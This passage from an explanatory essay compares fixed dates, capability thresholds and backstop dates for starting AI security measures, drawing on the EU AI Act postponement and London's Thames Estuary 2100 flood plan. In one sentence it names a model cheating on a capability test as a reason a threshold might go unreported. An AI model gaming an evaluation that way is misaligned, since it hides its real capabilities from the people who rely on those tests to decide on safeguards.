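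That day is certain only if lawmakers don't change it again. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amendments appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and were to take effect three days later, six days before the first duties were due to begin. Negotiators had agreed on the new dates on 7 May, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*. But the old date was still law, so a company that wanted to be sure of complying had to keep preparing until late July. If the standards are late again in 2027, companies may reasonably expect another postponement.

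A readiness trigger makes sense for these duties because a company can't easily follow an unfinished standard. It is riskier for defences against AI-assisted attacks, since a delay in the standard doesn't slow the attackers down.

### Adaptive planning

A planner can use both dates and triggers. In *adaptive planning*, the planner starts with measures that are useful whatever happens, then picks indicators to watch and decides in advance which value of an indicator will start the next measure. That value has to be low enough to leave time to finish the measure before it is needed. On set dates, the planner reviews whether the indicators, trigger values and planned measures still make sense.

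Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend choosing an indicator that suits the decision. Security measures should respond to what AI can do and whether it changes the balance between attackers and defenders, while changes to workforce policy can wait for evidence from the labour market. They also prefer comparing several imperfect indicators to trusting one, which makes sense given METR's difficulties with GPT-5.6 Sol.

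#### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has planned its flood defences this way since 2012, when England's Environment Agency published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, has protected the city from North Sea storm surges since the early 1980s. Rising seas will eventually make it inadequate, but nobody knows exactly when. The planners mainly assumed a rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100, and made sure the plan could adapt to as much as 2.7 metres.

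In 2012, the agency planned to maintain and repair the existing defences first, raise the river walls later, and upgrade or replace the Barrier later still, without committing to a new barrier. It keeps land available for future defences and monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and how often the Barrier has to close. It reviews the plan every five years, with a full review every ten. If the indicators change faster than expected, the agency can bring the later steps forward.

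After the first full review, the updated plan of 2023 brought forward the deadline for higher walls upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. With higher walls, the Barrier can stay open on more high tides, which reduces wear and leaves time for maintenance. The update also calls for a decision on the Barrier's future by 2040, which allows a lead time of 30 years to have an upgraded or new barrier working by 2070.

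The plan therefore contains dates, which the reviews correct. A borough that was planning to raise its walls by 2065 lost 15 of its remaining 42 years but still had 27 left. If an AI security deadline two years away moved earlier by the same proportion, a company would lose almost nine of its 24 months, which would be hard on anyone who had already signed a building contract.

AI planners would also need much more frequent reviews. The sea rises by millimetres a year, so little changes between two reviews of the Thames plan. But if AI time horizons double every four months, they double 15 times in five years. Xavier suggests quarterly or half-yearly reviews, though even a quarterly review can add three months to the testing delay. A planner can avoid some of that delay by letting an alarming test result trigger an immediate review.

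### Three rules in three futures

To compare these rules, suppose that in May 2026 a security team considers a measure with a lead time of six months. The danger begins when AI can do 40-hour tasks. That happens in April 2027 if time horizons double every three months, at the end of July 2027 if they double every four months, and in early July 2028 if they double every seven months. The team doesn't know which doubling time is right.

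It could set a completion date of 31 December 2027, start work when a model reaches the dangerous level of 40 hours, or use the early-warning rule and start at 10 hours, two doublings earlier. The table compares when the protection is ready with when the danger arrives.

| Rule | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish by 31 December 2027 | About 9 months late | 5 months late | 6 months early |
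| Start at 40 hours | 6 months late | 6 months late | 6 months late |
| Start at 10 hours, immediate test result | On time | 2 months early | 8 months early |
| Start at 10 hours, test result 2 months late | 2 months late | On time | 6 months early |

The fixed date works well only if progress is slow. Waiting to start until AI reaches the dangerous level makes the protection late by the whole lead time, however fast AI improves. The 10-hour threshold is on time in all three futures, but on the fastest trend it leaves no margin, so every week of testing delay makes the protection a week late.

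Under the 10-hour rule, the work may also never start, because nobody reports that a model has reached 10 hours. This could happen if the only good test becomes too easy, a model cheats on it, or a developer refuses access.

### What a backstop date adds

The team can guard against this by starting at 10 hours or at the end of June 2027, whichever comes first. The measure is then ready by 31 December 2027 even if every test fails, though the protection may be up to nine months late, as with the fixed date. If the tests work, the threshold triggers the work before the end of June 2027 in all three futures, so adding the date changes nothing.

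The backstop forces the team to start before AI reaches the threshold only if the doubling time is longer than about eight months. The team would then spend the money while AI was still well short of posing the danger. If progress stopped altogether, the measure might never be needed.

An earlier backstop reduces the delay if the tests fail. Suppose the team must start by the end of January 2027 and finishes by the end of July. If the tests fail, the team is now less than four months late on the fastest trend and on time on the middle one. But this backstop comes before the threshold whenever the doubling time is longer than about five months. On the slowest trend, the protection is ready 11 months early even if the tests work perfectly, compared with eight months early without the backstop.

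Choosing the backstop date therefore reopens part of the argument about timelines that a threshold was supposed to avoid. The sceptical director in Painter's example would probably object to an early date, but might accept a late one as insurance against bad tests.

### False alarms and legal uncertainty

Tests can also trigger unnecessary work, and testing more often to shorten the delay makes this more likely. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that a harmless model has reached 10 hours. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 19% with four tests and 46% with monthly tests.

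The team could wait for a second test to confirm each alarm. If the two tests make errors independently, the chance of a false alarm in a year of monthly testing falls to about 3%. If both use the same flawed tasks, the second adds little. Confirmation also takes time, which the team would not have on the fastest trend. A sensible compromise is to begin cheap early steps, such as design work and getting quotes, when the first test raises an alarm, and to sign the large contracts when the second confirms it.

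An accurate test can still lead to wasted work, because AI may reach 10 hours and then improve much more slowly. Less work is wasted if the security measure is useful anyway or the team can stop halfway.

If the rule is a law, the affected companies also don't know when their duties will begin, and they may dispute whether the trigger has occurred. With a result like METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, a company's lawyers would argue for the lowest of the three estimates. A law would have to specify which test counts, who runs it, how to treat cheating and how quickly an official must decide.

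The Commission's proposal addressed some of these problems. One body would have decided when the trigger had occurred, companies would then have had a fixed period to comply, and the backstops set the latest possible start. European lawmakers still found the proposal too uncertain. An authority that wants more certainty could fix dates for preparation, such as listing exposed machines or designing a secure site, and use a trigger only for the restrictions that follow.
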